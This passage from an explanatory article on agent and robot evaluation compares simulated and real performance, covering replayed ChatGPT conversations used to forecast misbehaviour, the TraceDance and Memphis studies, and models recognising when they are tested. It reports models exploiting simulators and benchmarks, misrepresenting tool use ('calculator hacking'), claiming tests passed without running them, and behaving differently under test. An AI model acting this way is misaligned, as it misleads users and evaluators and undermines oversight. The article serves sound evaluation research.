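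They then calculated the *Pearson correlation* between the programs' simulated and real scores, which is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation for success rates was only 0.18. Almost every program succeeded nearly all the time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely.

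One reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the programs had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped when it touched something. After Kadian and colleagues turned off sliding in the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844.

The correlation of 0.844 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried eleven levels of movement noise, each with sliding on and off, and reported the best combination, using the same nine programs and the same room throughout. With only nine programs, the result is also compatible with a true correlation from about 0.4 to 0.97. The setting that predicted best was not the most realistic in every respect, because it had no movement noise and real robots never move exactly as instructed.

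Newer simulators have done better with robots that handle objects. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned short videos of real scenes into simulated ones and compared general-purpose robot-control models in six real scenes and their simulated versions. The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81. On Libero, an older simulated benchmark, nearly all of the same models scored between 90% and 95%, even though some performed well on real robots and others badly.

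Jain and colleagues got these correlations only after briefly training each model on about 350 demonstrations from other simulated scenes. Without this training, the simulator couldn't rank the models reliably, and too much of it lowered the correlation again. The simulated tests therefore appear to use slightly altered versions of the models. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the usual simulator with a neural network trained to imitate the physical world, and its results had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real robot tests across eight models.

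### Correct rankings and wrong success rates

Even a perfect correlation doesn't mean that the scores are right. Suppose a company has tested three agents on a benchmark and on its own work:

| Agent | Benchmark | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 65% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 35% |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is correct, but the benchmark overstates the agents' success rates by an average of 30 points. Adding the same number to every benchmark score, or multiplying every score by the same positive factor, doesn't change the correlation, so a high correlation doesn't rule out this kind of error. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports a mild case, with strong correlations on four tasks but slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality.

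*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which describes a simulator for surgical robots, therefore reports the *mean bias error* as well:

MBE = (1/N) Σ (S_i − R_i)

Here S_i is agent i's success rate in simulation, R_i is its success rate in reality, and N is the number of agents. This is the gap averaged over agents.

Robotics papers also report *mean maximum rank violation*, which measures how serious the ranking errors are. For each agent, the researchers look at every pair that includes it and that the simulator ranks in the wrong order, and take the largest difference in real performance within a pair. They then average these differences over all the agents, counting zero for an agent with no wrongly ranked pairs. If a fourth agent, D, scores 85% on the benchmark and 40% in use, the benchmark wrongly ranks it above B, which does 10 points better in use. The values for the four agents are then 0,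 10, 0 and 10, which average 5 points. Adding D also lowers the correlation to 0.77.

A company that has already decided to buy an agent mainly needs the ranking, but one that is deciding whether to use an agent at all needs the success rate. Estimates of that rate from benchmark scores can be wrong. For the first three agents, the real score equals 1.5 times the benchmark score minus 70, but this rule predicts 57.5% for D, which succeeds only 40% of the time. A rule based on old agents will overestimate a new one that has memorised the benchmark or learned to exploit it.

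The choice of agents affects these statistics too. Adding one agent that fails everywhere can raise the correlation a lot without helping anyone choose between the good ones. Rankings are also unstable when there are very few agents. *H2RBench* (2026) pools results across tasks because each task has only four methods to compare.

### Replaying records of use

Developers of language-model agents can build tests from past user requests. RealClawBench turned logged sessions into self-contained tasks, but this meant dropping or rewriting many of them. A simpler approach is to stop a recorded conversation partway through and let a different model continue it.

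OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced that the company had begun simulating deployment before releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They randomly sample ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. A grading model then counts how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and these rates are the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations to check the forecast.

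The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It compared forecasts from replays with forecasts from a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, a rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their method and forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they later corrected two errors in the comparison figures. Overall, the replays predicted the rates no better than assuming that each would stay the same as for the previous model. The replays had the smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, they had the smaller error in 8.

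The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the test environment and the real one, even though the conversations came from real use. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

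Outsiders can use public conversations instead, with some loss of accuracy. Forecasts from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations.

Developers can also search such records for situations in which an agent has already gone wrong. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this on request. A developer describes a bad habit, such as claiming that tests passed without running them, and the system searches the logs for examples. It cuts each session off just before the original agent misbehaved, and another model writes the next turn. The system built 107 small benchmarks, with 4,125 cases in total, from 252,557 sessions.

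Nine leading models responded appropriately in only 26.7% of cases on average. Every case comes from a moment when an earlier agent had failed, so this result doesn't mean that the models misbehave in 73% of ordinary work. About 38% of the failed responses, or roughly 28% of all responses, showed the bad habit itself. The rest avoided it but fell short in some other way.

The benchmarks are more useful for finding particular weaknesses than for estimating how often they occur in real use. The models passed 67.9% of cases that required a correctly written tool call, but only 8.1% of those that required a check before continuing. Developers could use such cases to see whether a new version has improved. To learn how often such failures occur in real use, they would need a random sample of sessions, including the many in which nothing went wrong.

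### When the agent departs from the record

Min and colleagues grade only the next turn, without carrying it out. Williams and colleagues also stop after one reply in their main study. They have little choice, because a log contains only what happened after the original agent's action. For example, if the original agent asked a user which export page was slow, and a new agent starts editing a file instead, the log contains the user's answer but doesn't show whether the edit would have worked or whether the user would have objected.

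These departures add up quickly. A new agent that takes the same action as the original at 95% of steps has only a 36% chance of following the record for 20 steps. A replay of one turn therefore can't show whether the agent would have recovered from a mistake, or whether a reasonable first step would have led to trouble later. The new agent might also never have reached the situation where the replay starts, since an older agent helped create it.

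One remedy is to simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. Williams and colleagues used a language model to do this for coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past results and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to pick out the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of this help. The simulated results could still be wrong, because this test only measured how convincing they were.

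In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) simulated an entire task from one real attempt. In that attempt, the model GPT-6.1 Sol directed two workers in Cairo by chat, with five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many desk lamps as possible. The attempt produced two lamps. Ahmed and Khalil then used the messages and receipts to simulate the first two shifts, with a language model playing the workers, shops and city.

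The simulation includes 23 businesses that the workers or the agent had dealt with, and it copies any stock and prices the workers saw. For facts nobody had observed, such as another shop's stock, the researchers drew a value from a plausible range. Without advice, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp in the simulation and often repeated mistakes it had made in the real task, such as buying too few stands. With a page of advice on where to buy parts and who could wire them, it delivered 9.2. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2.2 without the advice and 4.6 with it.

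Ahmed and Khalil explain why they started from the model's own attempt with a bound on the simulator's error:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σ E[ε(h, a)]

J is the agent's expected score in each world, R_max is the highest possible score, and the sum runs over the steps of the task. ε(h, a) is the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions of what happens next, given the history h and the agent's action a. The average is over the situations this agent would reach in the real world, so a simulator can be very inaccurate about shops an agent never contacts without affecting that agent's score.

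Another agent may contact those shops, though. The researchers call the resulting mistakes *coverage error*, and none of their checks measures it. In GPT-6.1 Sol's runs without advice, 67.3% of the simulator's log entries that mentioned a business mentioned only businesses from the known 23. The share was lower for Claude Opus 5.5, so its score probably depends more on invented facts.

Even the observed facts can be uncertain. Real technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases. Ahmed and Khalil calculate that estimating that rate to within 10 points with 90% confidence would take about 65 cases, or 13 more projects of this kind. (At the same rate, 95% confidence requires 92 tasks.) In the simulation, an error in the file of facts caused the technicians who did the wiring to keep all 20 of their promises. The researchers say they have no evidence that scores in the simulation predict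 how an agent would do with real workers, since they have only one real attempt for comparison.

### Agents that can recognise a test

An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, for example by checking its work more carefully or avoiding an action it would otherwise take. The test would then misrepresent how the agent behaves in real use, even if the tasks were exactly right. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioral tests.

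Williams and colleagues published the latest available rates, for GPT-5.2. They gave complete records of the model's work to a separate copy of it and asked it whether each record came from a test or from real use. They also used monitoring models to look for signs of awareness in the model's written reasoning.

| Source of the records | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions being in a test of behaviour | Reasoning considers how others oversee its work |
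|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The tests for scheming check whether a model will secretly work against its developers' wishes. Across the conventional tests in the study, the copy classified between 98.9% and 100% of records as tests. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or instructions to create a file called "solution.py".

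These rates show that the records contain enough information to tell most tests from ChatGPT conversations, but not that GPT-5.2 noticed the difference while working, because the copy saw the whole record and was asked directly. The rates based on written reasoning are closer to what the model does unprompted, but a model can react to a sign without writing about it.

The comparison is also less informative for coding agents. The real conversations came from ChatGPT and excluded OpenAI's coding product, so SWE-bench may have stood out from them partly because its tasks involve programming. Real coding sessions might look more like tests than ordinary chats do.

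The effect of recognition on a score depends on these rates and on how much the agent's success rate changes when it thinks it is in a test. Suppose an agent's success rate is 10 points higher when it thinks it is in a test, and it recognises 99% of tests but mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. Recognition then adds (0.99 − 0.05) × 10 = 9.4 points to the gap. If thinking it is in a test doesn't change the agent's success rate, recognition adds nothing, even if the agent recognises every test. For replayed conversations, the two percentages are almost equal, so recognition should add very little in either case.

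An evaluator could measure the effect by giving an agent the same tasks in two forms, one with the usual signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary work. The software company can avoid most of the problem by sending its 92 sampled requests through the normal queue, with their original wording and file names, rather than copying them into a folder called "evaluation".
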